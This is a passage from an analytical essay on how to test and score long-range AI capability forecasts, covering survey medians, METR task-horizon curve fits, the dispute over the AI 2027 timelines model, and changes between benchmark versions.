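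One solution is to let a panel decide which outcome occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks experts and other forecasters about AI. The institute described several scenarios for 2030 and asked what share of panelists would later say that each was the closest match to reality. The average expert answered 23% for the "rapid" scenario. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute at first presented this figure as the probability of the scenario, then restored the original wording after criticism.

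An answer of 23% fits two quite different readings. One expert may be sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario and that most of the rest will choose a slower one. Another may see a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose the rapid scenario. The panel's vote makes the question possible to score, but the experts have forecast the panel's opinion. The panel also chooses only the closest match, so a scenario can win the vote even if many of its details are wrong.

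A precise definition can also be hard to check. The definition of an Automated Coder depends on whether a company would rather dismiss its engineers than stop using AI, a choice the company may never face. Outsiders would have to infer the answer from hiring, spending and interviews, and insiders might disagree with one another. People could therefore still dispute the date of an Automated Coder well after the event.

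### Claims that can fail early

Even when a walk-forward test is impossible, events can sometimes disprove a forecast long before its date. A forecast that something will not happen before 2054 is disproved if it happens sooner, whereas a forecast that it will happen by 2054 can be confirmed early but can't be disproved until 2054 has passed.

In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, for example, the median date for AI solving an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The Millennium problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. The survey was the fourth in a series that began in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, the task was "Solving long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics such as a Millennium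 Prize problem", according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Researchers then expected it in 27 years, or around 2050, so the date had moved later by 2024.

AI did the task in less than two years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof that smooth fluid motion obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in a finite time. An internal OpenAI system produced the proof, and OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) covered the result the same day. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the task should count as done even if the survey's wording, "problems", requires more than one.

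VentureBeat reports that the survey asked when tasks would be *feasible*, which makes this test even more one-sided. Solving the problem proves it was feasible, but if nobody had solved it by 2054, a defender of an earlier date could still have said that AI was capable of it and no company had tried hard enough.

### What one early event says about a distribution

Each survey respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities, according to *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). An analyst fits a continuous curve to each respondent's answers and then combines the curves. The median is the year in which the combined probability reaches 50%. Some of that probability lies in the first few years, so the forecast is compatible with AI solving such a problem before 2054.

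How much lies there depends on the curve's shape, which the median does not reveal. Suppose the chance per year is constant and the median is 30 years away. The probability of the event within 21 months, the time from December 2024 to September 2026, is then

1 − 2^(−1.75/30) ≈ 4%.

If the chance instead starts near zero and rises, as in a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 2 and the same median, the probability is about 0.45%, nearly nine times smaller. The early proof would then be a severe surprise, rather than the moderate one it would be under the first curve. These curves are only illustrations, but they show why nobody can score the survey's forecast from its median alone.

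An early event rules out any forecast that gave it no chance, and it counts against other forecasts in proportion to how little chance they gave it. It can't show how good the rest of the distribution was. Once the event has happened, there is no longer an answer to whether the panel gave too much weight to the 2030s compared with the 2060s. A striking miss also looks more damning than it is when someone has picked it from a long list. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, so even a well-calibrated panel would probably see one or two arrive surprisingly early.

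Using every task gives a fairer check. The tester finds the date by which the panel gave each task a 10% chance, waits for those dates to pass, and counts how many tasks AI had done in time. AI should have done about a tenth of them. A much higher share means the panel's dates were too late, and none on a long list suggests they were too early. This check can be run before the median dates arrive. Its weakness is that one advance in AI may complete several tasks at once, so the 39 tasks provide much less evidence than 39 independent trials would.

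Other forecasts of the same kind of event did better, though how much better is hard to tell. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The two illustrative curves above give 31% and 23% by the end of that year. If those were the survey's figures, an event by 2040 would be modest evidence in favour of the LEAP experts, by between two and three to one. The LEAP question was also easier to satisfy, because substantial help from AI was enough.

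A forecast with a deadline can be scored whether or not the event happens. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa on the forecasting site Metaculus, set a deadline of July 2025. The 73 forecasters gave a combined probability of 1%, and the deadline passed without a solution. They scored almost perfectly, yet the first solution came only 14 months later. Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, which he now calls "woefully off". His Brier score is 0.86. This proper scoring rule squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecast gets 0 and a 50% forecast gets 0.25.

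### The forecasts that resolve first

Scoring only the forecasts that have resolved so far can mislead when the claims are one-sided. Among forecasts of a distant first event, only those whose event has already happened have resolved, and these will tend to look too slow. Paleka and colleagues found this selection problem in sets of resolved questions, and it also affects reviews of AI forecasts.

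The bias affects part of Todd's review, which concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months. He wrote it in October 2026, and several of the forecasts were for the end of that year. Most forecasters had expected AI to reach an 80% task horizon of three hours by then. AI reached it in April, so Todd could already count those forecasts as too slow. He could not yet count a forecast that looked too fast as wrong, because it still had two months to come true.

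Forecasts for the end of 2025 avoid this problem because all their outcomes are known. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by then, and the figure was 5.7%. This was also an underestimate, but a smaller one than those in mathematics. Some of the early misses are so large that the bias is unlikely to explain them. For example, Todd predicted that AI would score 97% in 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and it had reached 94% by September 2026.

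### Untestable now, or never

A forecast is untestable now if nothing observable today could show it to be wrong, and unfalsifiable if no observation at any date could. "AI will do all AI research by 2035" is untestable now because its deadline is years away, but it can be checked in 2036 if people have agreed on what counts. "AI will eventually do all AI research" is unfalsifiable because it has no deadline. Critics who call long-range forecasts unfalsifiable often mean only that they are untestable now, which is a much weaker complaint.

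No single outcome can contradict a forecast that gives an event a 50% chance. A tester can still score the forecast with a proper scoring rule, compare it with a rival forecast, and check whether about half of many such forecasts came true.

Several prominent forecasts will soon be testable. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. From 1 January 2028, both forecasts can be found wrong as well as right. The April update from Kokotajlo and colleagues put Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder at mid-2028, so that forecast becomes informative at about the same time.

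If a forecaster's median date passes without the event, that is only weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by mid-2028 and a sceptic gives 5%. If it arrives by then, the outcome favours the first forecaster by ten to one (50 to 5), but if it doesn't, the outcome favours the sceptic by slightly less than two to one (95 to 50). There would be strong evidence against the first forecaster only if the Automated Coder still hadn't arrived by the date by which they had given it a 90% chance, which may be many years later.

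The same caution applies to *AI 2027*. Its authors' median forecasts for AGI were later than 2027, so they gave it less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, they calculate, the scenario's rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 instead of during 2027. This adjustment is useful for making a new forecast, but a tester has to score the original dates, because a scenario can't be found late if its dates are revised to fit the latest measurements.

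The November forecasts are also conditional on "no substantial deliberate slowdown", yet in the same post the forecasters urge AI companies to pause or slow down. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasts can change the outcomes they predict, and here the forecasters are openly trying to change the outcome. If companies pause in 2027, the condition fails and the forecast can't be scored. If they slow down only a little, people will disagree about whether the slowdown was substantial, and they will already know which answer helps the forecasters. Settling this fairly would require a definition of "substantial" published before the slowdown.

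## Can the record so far choose between curves that part later?

Forecasts of automated coding often extend METR's task horizon years past the latest measurement, so the result depends on which curve the forecaster extends. Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases where several theories fit the evidence about equally well, so the evidence is not enough to choose between them.

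A good score at a lead time of six months is almost no evidence about which curve to use at five years. Suppose two curves start from the same task horizon and doubling time, but one bends slightly upward. On a logarithmic scale, the gap between them grows with the square of the lead time. If the gap is a tenth of a doubling after six months, the bending curve's task horizon is only 7% longer, which is far less than METR's measurement error. Five years is ten times as long, so the gap is then 100 times as large, which is ten doublings, or a factor of 1,024.

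### Four curves fitted to METR's data

A 2026 reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, shows the same thing with real measurements. It assigns each AI system an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the time people need for the task, but it can vary a lot among tasks of the same length. The reanalysis then tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. Under the linear shape, the task horizon doubles about every 4.3 months.

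| Growth of ability | Task horizon passes one month | Task horizon passes 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | None given |

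The author links the 125-year threshold to the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder. The linear and quadratic curves reach one month of work ten months apart and 125 years of work 31 months apart, yet they score nearly the same on the existing data. When the author left out one observation at a time and predicted it from the rest, the curves' total scores differed by at most about six points. Their Brier scores were almost identical.

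This is a gap-filling test, not a walk-forward one. But the record is so short that a walk-forward test could cover only lead times at which these curves are still nearly the same.

The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and then updates it with the data. Here the data hardly changed the prior for the date of infinity, so any date read off that curve mostly reflects the analyst's own assumption.

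At the higher threshold, an error in the level of the task horizon shifts the forecast date less than an error in the shape of the curve. The reanalysis gives two versions of the 80% task horizon, one for tasks of average difficulty for their length and one for tasks picked at random. The second is roughly ten times shorter, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate. METR staff disputed that gap in the comments, but even at full size it delays the date when the linear curve reaches each threshold by 20 months. Switching from the linear curve to the quadratic one brings the date forward by 12 months at the lower threshold and 34 months at the higher.

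Some of the bend in the record may come from using human time as the scale for task difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, difficulty hardly rises. An AI system whose ability improves at a constant rate would cross that range quickly, so growth in the task horizon would seem to speed up and then slow down. Leading systems crossed most of that range in 2023 and 2024, so a forecaster who fits a curve to those years may be extrapolating a pattern caused by the choice of tasks.

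The average growth rate is more certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The one possible exception is a bias that only METR's unpublished data would reveal. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the true doubling time would differ.

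### The doubling-difficulty parameter

The AI Futures Model expresses much of the choice between curves in one number, *d*, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the task horizon becomes. The model measures difficulty in effective compute, the amount of computation that would be needed to match an AI system's performance using the training methods of a fixed reference date. If the next doubling needs τ orders of magnitude of effective compute, the one after needs *d*τ, the third *d*²τ, and so on. In total, *n* doublings need

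τ(1 + *d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ⁻¹) = τ(1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*).

When *d* is 1, every doubling is equally hard and growth is exponential. When *d* is above 1, growth is slower than exponential. When *d* is below 1, the total never exceeds τ/(1 − *d*), so the task horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress. The paper's median for *d* is 0.92.

To see the effect in months, suppose that effective compute grows steadily and that the next doubling takes four months.

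| Doublings from now | Months if *d* = 1 | Months if *d* = 0.92 | Months if *d* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 20.0 | 17.0 | 14.8 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 28.3 | 21.4 |
| 15 | 60.0 | 35.7 | 24.3 |
| Infinitely many | Never | 50.0 | 26.7 |

The curves for 1 and 0.92 are about ten days apart after two doublings and two years apart after 15. Beyond that, the gap grows without limit.

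The effect is even larger in the full model. With the default settings, changing only *d* from 0.92 to 1 delays superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With a faster set of parameters, designed to match a 2027 arrival, changing *d* from 0.85 to 1 delays it from December 2027 to November 2034. The delay probably compounds because automating coding later also delays AI's help with the research that follows.

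The past record does not settle the value of *d*. If a doubling takes four months now, a *d* of 0.92 implies that it took about nine months ten doublings ago. Growth has sped up, but a single trend break in 2024 explains that just as well. The two explanations differ mainly about the future. After a single break, the doubling time stays at four months, whereas with a *d* of 0.92 it falls to 1.7 months after ten more doublings.

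In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement over superexponential growth as one of the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from the task horizon. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers, which needs far fewer doublings to reach the required level. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the speed-up minus one. The speed-up minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months if the doubling time stays constant. If each doubling took 8% less time than the last, it would take about 19 months, so the choice of curve changes the forecast by only about two months.

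The starting value matters much more. Lifland and colleagues cite evidence for a present speed-up of anywhere from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. Starting from 1.5 would take 26 months, and starting from 4 would take 13. This is still a better position for a forecaster, because researchers can improve their measurements of today's speed-up without waiting.

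### The dispute over AI 2027's timelines model

The best-known argument about underdetermination in AI forecasting concerns the model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI system that can do any coding task that the leading company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods started from an 80% task horizon of 15 minutes and extended it to the level each forecaster thought sufficient, which was 1.5 months of work for one and ten years for another. The forecasters gave a 40% to 45% probability to a superexponential curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before (*d* = 0.9).

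titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected in June 2025 that this curve had neither empirical nor conceptual support. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist. The 10% figure came with no explanation and no margin of error, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model. One of the supporting arguments pointed the wrong way. The forecasters had noted that companies were releasing models sooner after training, and took this as a sign of accelerating growth. titotal showed that shorter delays make progress look faster than it is, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

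titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's 11 data points to show how little the data constrained the choice of curve. Both had three adjustable parameters and fitted about equally well. One was the model's own type of curve, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the one before, and it reached infinity by 2030. The other gave a task horizon of a few months at that date.

titotal also drew six curves that a forecaster could defend by giving more weight to some data points than to others. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from mid-2026 to never. The record has since ruled out the two fastest, at least as titotal drew them. Both passed an 80% task horizon of 1.5 months, or about 250 working hours, in mid-2026. In November 2026, METR's leading measurement was only about a work week. One of the two was the *AI 2027* model's own superexponential curve, run with one forecaster's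 median settings. New data can eliminate extreme curves in this way fairly soon, but several of the middle ones are still open.

#### The hindcast and the bug

titotal's most productive objection came from running the model backwards from 2025, as a kind of hindcast. The model multiplies the pace of research by a factor that grows as AI becomes more capable. Run backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%.

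The AI Futures Project answered late in 2025 in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, and traced the mismatch to a bug. The factor was supposed to rise from about 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. The code interpolated the factor itself, so that halfway there it was

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06.

Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, which gives

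1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87.

The faulty version therefore predicted that research would speed up far too early. When it was run backwards in time, its speedup multiplier also fell below 1, which would mean that AI tools had once slowed research down. Fixing this bug alone made the median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder nine months later.

With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched the past much better, and the exponential curve matched the earliest points worse. The authors attribute the good match partly to luck, since they had not run a hindcast before publishing, and they add that running one would have revealed the bug. A hindcast would have exposed a nine-month error with almost no effort, though it could not have shown that the model's forecast was right.

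Another critic, Peter Johnson, found further problems. The authors corrected everything he and titotal had pointed out and made a few smaller changes of their own. Together, these changes moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The authors paid each critic $500 and called corrections of this size normal in a young field.

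titotal had other complaints about the code and its presentation. A widely shared graph of the forecast did not come from the model at all, and the authors later found that it contained a bug of its own. The second, more complex method appeared to rest on a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. In fact the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. The authors reply that the curve informed those judgments, but they accept that their explanation was unclear, and they dropped RE-Bench from the next model.

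#### The case for the superexponential curve

The authors still defend superexponential growth, and now think they should have given it a probability above 45%. Their case is mainly conceptual. They agree with titotal that the recent speed-up in the data is weak evidence for such growth, and they accept that no available data could give the certainty that physicists expect.

Their main argument starts from METR's definition of the task horizon, which measures a task's length by the time people need to complete it. An AI system that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such a system ever arrives, growth must become superexponential before then.

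titotal doubts the premise. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, for people as well as AI systems, and if that continues, the task horizon stays finite however capable the system is. Suppose an AI system has a fixed chance *q* of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its 80% task horizon is then about 0.22/*q* hours. Halving *q* doubles the task horizon, but it never becomes infinite unless mistakes stop altogether.

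Lifland answers that a fast AI system can try again. In his example, a coder that works 100 times as fast as a person makes 100 independent attempts in the time allowed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. This works only if the coder can recognise a successful attempt, and current systems are weak at judging work that a computer cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest tests, AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

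The authors also argue that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI system that has learned these for a one-year project has most of what it needs for a two-year project. Very short tasks, they argue, depend more on separate pieces of knowledge, which the system has to learn one by one. titotal suspects the reverse for language models, since there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

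To quantify his intuition, Lifland estimated how hard various doublings were, and only then worked out what value of *d* his estimates implied. He got about 0.93 from comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks, and about 0.7 from comparing weeks with years. By his own estimates, a constant *d* is too aggressive for short tasks and too cautious for long ones. He kept it because he found no better function that was as simple, and because 0.7 matched the past poorly.

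With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a *d* of 0.9, the curve becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. A Reddit user cut the starting task horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median arrival of 2035. The forecasters reply that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on the level of capability. This answer works, because 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes, so the first doubling would take about 16 years and the curve would not become infinite for more than 160 years. But the forecast is then only as good as the measured doubling time at today's level, which the forecasters put at 4.5 months in April 2025 and at 5.5 to 6 months that December.

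The conceptual arguments make it reasonable to give superexponential growth substantial weight, but they are much weaker evidence about when it will start. The argument from infinity would hold even if growth stayed exponential until shortly before the end. The authors expect growth to become superexponential sooner, and they call this a best guess. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 cannot determine the timing either, because curves with quite different values of *d* nearly coincide over a single year.

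### Whether to act on such a model

titotal's strongest words are about how people use the model. titotal has no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise, but is "most against" people "basing life decisions on them", which some readers of *AI 2027* had done. In physics, titotal writes, a model needs a strong conceptual justification or a successful test against data before anyone relies on it. titotal offers no rival forecast, and recommends plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty and would not end in disaster if the planner turned out to be badly wrong.

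The authors reply that people cannot put off decisions until someone has validated a model. Lifland's example is a student choosing whether to go to law school, which has a high upfront cost and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AI is in effect assuming that it will not transform legal work soon, while one who avoids all long commitments is assuming that it might. Since some estimate is unavoidable, the authors would rather base it on a flawed model plus judgment than on judgment alone. They compare their scenario to war games about Taiwan, which help military planners prepare without predicting the course of a war.

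Lifland also finds the advice to plan for extreme uncertainty hard to apply, because it could lead to very different plans depending on what "extreme uncertainty" means. It could mean spreading the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next thousand years, or giving some weight to AI company executives who expect AGI within a few years.

The authors are right that refusing to give a number does not remove the assumption, but that does not show that their model improves on an unaided guess. Lifland says his explicit models "seem far superior" to his earlier estimates, but nobody can yet check either against the date a superhuman coder arrives.

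The size of the corrections suggests relying on the model only for decisions that the corrections would not change. Suppose a student would regret going to law school if a superhuman coder arrived by the end of 2027, and would be glad of it otherwise. If the regret would be as large as the benefit, the student should go only if the probability of arrival by then is below 50%. The original model gives 55% and the corrected one gives 30%, so the correction reverses the decision, and the student should not base it on the model. For a second student, whose benefit would be three times the regret, the threshold is 75%, and both versions favour going. This student can use the model despite its flaws, and the plan also follows titotal's advice because it would survive a large error in the forecast.

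### An S-curve fitted to the same data

Both the four-curve reanalysis and titotal's set of six included a saturating curve. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, made the fullest case for such a curve in February. They fitted an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off, to the 50% task horizons of 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, on 6 June 2025, so by their estimate the slowdown had already begun.

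METR had considered an S-curve and rejected it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. A logistic curve, the usual S-curve, starts out as an exponential and falls below it by a percentage equal to the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling, it is only 5% below the exponential. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so a 5% difference would be too small to detect. If the early part of the curve is kept almost unchanged, moving the inflection point one doubling time later also doubles the ceiling.

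Ge and colleagues report that their S-curve fits much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. These figures imply typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But both measure only in-sample fit, and the S-curve has three parameters while the exponential has two. The two methods also minimise different errors. METR fits the logarithm of the task horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally whether the horizon is short or long. Ge and colleagues fit the minutes themselves, so a 10% miss on a recent model with a 170-minute horizon adds 289 to the total squared error. Even a tenfold miss on an early model with a horizon of a few seconds adds almost nothing, so the S-curve mainly describes the last few models.

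They acknowledge most of these limits. Their stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They also ask for later data to decide which curve gave the better forecast, and ten months of that data now exist.

METR's values on the old task set were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released that July, so the curve must have been at roughly 100 minutes in June. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so a June inflection implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, or a little over three hours. The values below are from METR's updates, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

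| AI system | METR published the value in | Reported task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | 5.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

METR's new task set accounts for a little of the rise. Among the models METR measured on both sets, GPT-5 had the largest upward revision, at 55%. Raising the single S-curve's ceiling by that much brings it only to about five hours, far below the last three systems in the table. The single S-curve has failed. It had begun to look doubtful even before it was published, because METR had released a value for Claude Opus 4.5 in December that Ge and colleagues did not include.

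They also proposed a more elaborate model, in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for its trained ability to reason. The inflection points fall in November 2024 and June 2026, so this model stays close to METR's old trend until about July 2026 and levels off afterwards. If the 173 minutes that METR measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max doubled every 196 days, as in the old trend, it would reach about 6.4 hours in July. By then, both curves would have reached at least half their ceilings, so their product could rise at most fourfold, to about 26 hours, which is less than a work week of about 40 hours.

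This comparison is rougher because METR changed its tasks again for the November update, published as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Still, the plateau the model predicted has not appeared. Faisal reports that the task horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

The reasoning behind the two-part model may be right even if its numbers are wrong. Ge and colleagues argue that exponential growth has depended on a series of breakthroughs, each taking over as the last one fades, and that it will end if the breakthroughs stop. An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, gives a more specific reason to expect slower growth. Its author thinks the fast pace comes from companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, and that it will ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of their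 computation. That slowdown has not appeared yet either, but the forecast has another year to run, and outsiders can check its stated cause as well as the curve.

Growth has also been faster than the old exponential trend. According to Planned Obsolescence, that trend implied a task horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and Cotra's median forecast in January was 24 hours. But the same measurements do not show whether growth is superexponential. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is within the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for models released since 2023, so steady exponential growth at the recent pace can account for the measurements.

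Telling a *d* of 0.92 from a *d* of 1 will take longer than rejecting a low ceiling did. If the next doubling takes four months, the two curves will be one doubling apart after about 20 months. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 extended more than one doubling above the estimate, so even then a single measurement that precise could not tell the curves apart.

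## Will the measuring instrument last as long as the forecast?

METR published three versions of its task set in the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026. It would take about that long to tell a *d* of 0.92 from a *d* of 1. Anyone who forecasts a task horizon ten years ahead therefore assumes both that AI systems will improve at a certain rate and that a test will exist in ten years whose scores mean what they mean today. If the test changes, the forecast can miss even if AI systems improve exactly as the forecaster expected.

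A percentage score stops being useful as it nears 100%. The task horizon is measured in hours, which have no upper limit, but testers can measure it only with tasks that AI systems sometimes fail. Suppose a system's 80% task horizon is a fifth of its 50% task horizon. By METR's formula, a system with a 50% task horizon of 100 hours would then succeed at 74% of 30-hour tasks, and a system with one of 200 hours would succeed at 84%. On ten such tasks, doubling the horizon would add about one success. A lucky run or a fault in the scoring program could produce the same difference.

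### METR's ceiling

In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The improvement lasted a few months at most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the leading systems completed most of its tasks. According to Planned Obsolescence, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that month had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. On 8 May, METR could give only a lower bound for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

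Near the ceiling, the results depend more on how the analyst fits the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps a fit from producing extreme values. Correcting it lowered the 50% task horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, which made growth look slower.

The human times are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move task horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the errors were the same at every task length, the growth rate would not change. But in a January note on the measure's limits,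 METR reports staff member Tom Cunningham's worry that errors confined to the long tasks could have distorted the apparent speed-up in 2025.

Benchmarks now include longer tasks. In April, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line codebase. This does not give the agents a task horizon of weeks, which would require about a 50% success rate across a broad set of tasks that long. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues raised the upper limit of the main measure. According to Newsroom America, it added more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Even so, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities in their title as "getting harder to measure".

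### From one version to the next

When testers replace one version of a test with another, someone has to work out how the old scores translate into new ones. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, did this for seven systems that METR had measured on both its 2025 task set and its January 2026 one. The fitted line was

log₂(new task horizon) = α + β log₂(old task horizon).

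If β is 1, every new value is the old one multiplied by the same constant, and both versions give the same doubling time. Costa estimated β at 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that estimate, ten doublings on the old version would be about 12 on the new one.

Suppose the two versions agree today and the task horizon on the old version doubles every six months. The table shows how many times longer the task horizon would be on the new version than on the old, for Costa's estimate and both ends of the interval.

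| Lead time | β = 1.021 | β = 1.206 | β = 1.390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.01 | 1.15 | 1.31 |
| 5 years | 1.2 | 4.2 | 15 |
| 10 years | 1.3 | 17 | 223 |

The 15% difference at six months is much smaller than METR's margin of error, but at ten years a forecast that is exactly right on one version is wrong by a factor of 17 on the other.

For models released since 2023, METR's estimate of the doubling time was 165 days on the old version of its task set and 131 days on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the quantity it measures has changed a little, though it considers the new set better overall. A 2025 forecast that the task horizon will pass one month by a certain date is therefore incomplete unless it names the version, as Costa wants every forecast to do.

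Seven systems are too few to establish that the scale stretched. METR's January table has seven systems with values on both versions, presumably the ones Costa used. The same regression on that table gives a slope of about 1.26, and the difference from 1.206 probably reflects METR's later correction. Without the two versions of GPT-4, the slope is about 1.03. Those two models date from 2023 and had task horizons of a few minutes, while the other five date from 2025 and had horizons of about one to five hours. Nearly all of the stretch comes from the gap between these two groups.

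Costa checked the result by dropping one system at a time, which gave slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. This check could not show how much the result depends on GPT-4, because one of its two versions always remained. For a forecast that starts from today's task horizon, how the two scales compare among recent systems matters more. The table shows little stretching among the five recent systems, but they span little more than two doublings, which is too few to rule out stretching.

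Costa acknowledges that the comparison is weak. With seven systems, it had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure was at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems with the same noise and spread of scores. The method also treats the old values as exact, although METR's intervals for them are wide.

The slope also depends on the scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 when the scores were converted to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one), but 1.984 with plain logarithms of the same scores. An analyst who says that two versions agree is therefore also claiming that a particular scale is the right one.

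### Gaps in the public record

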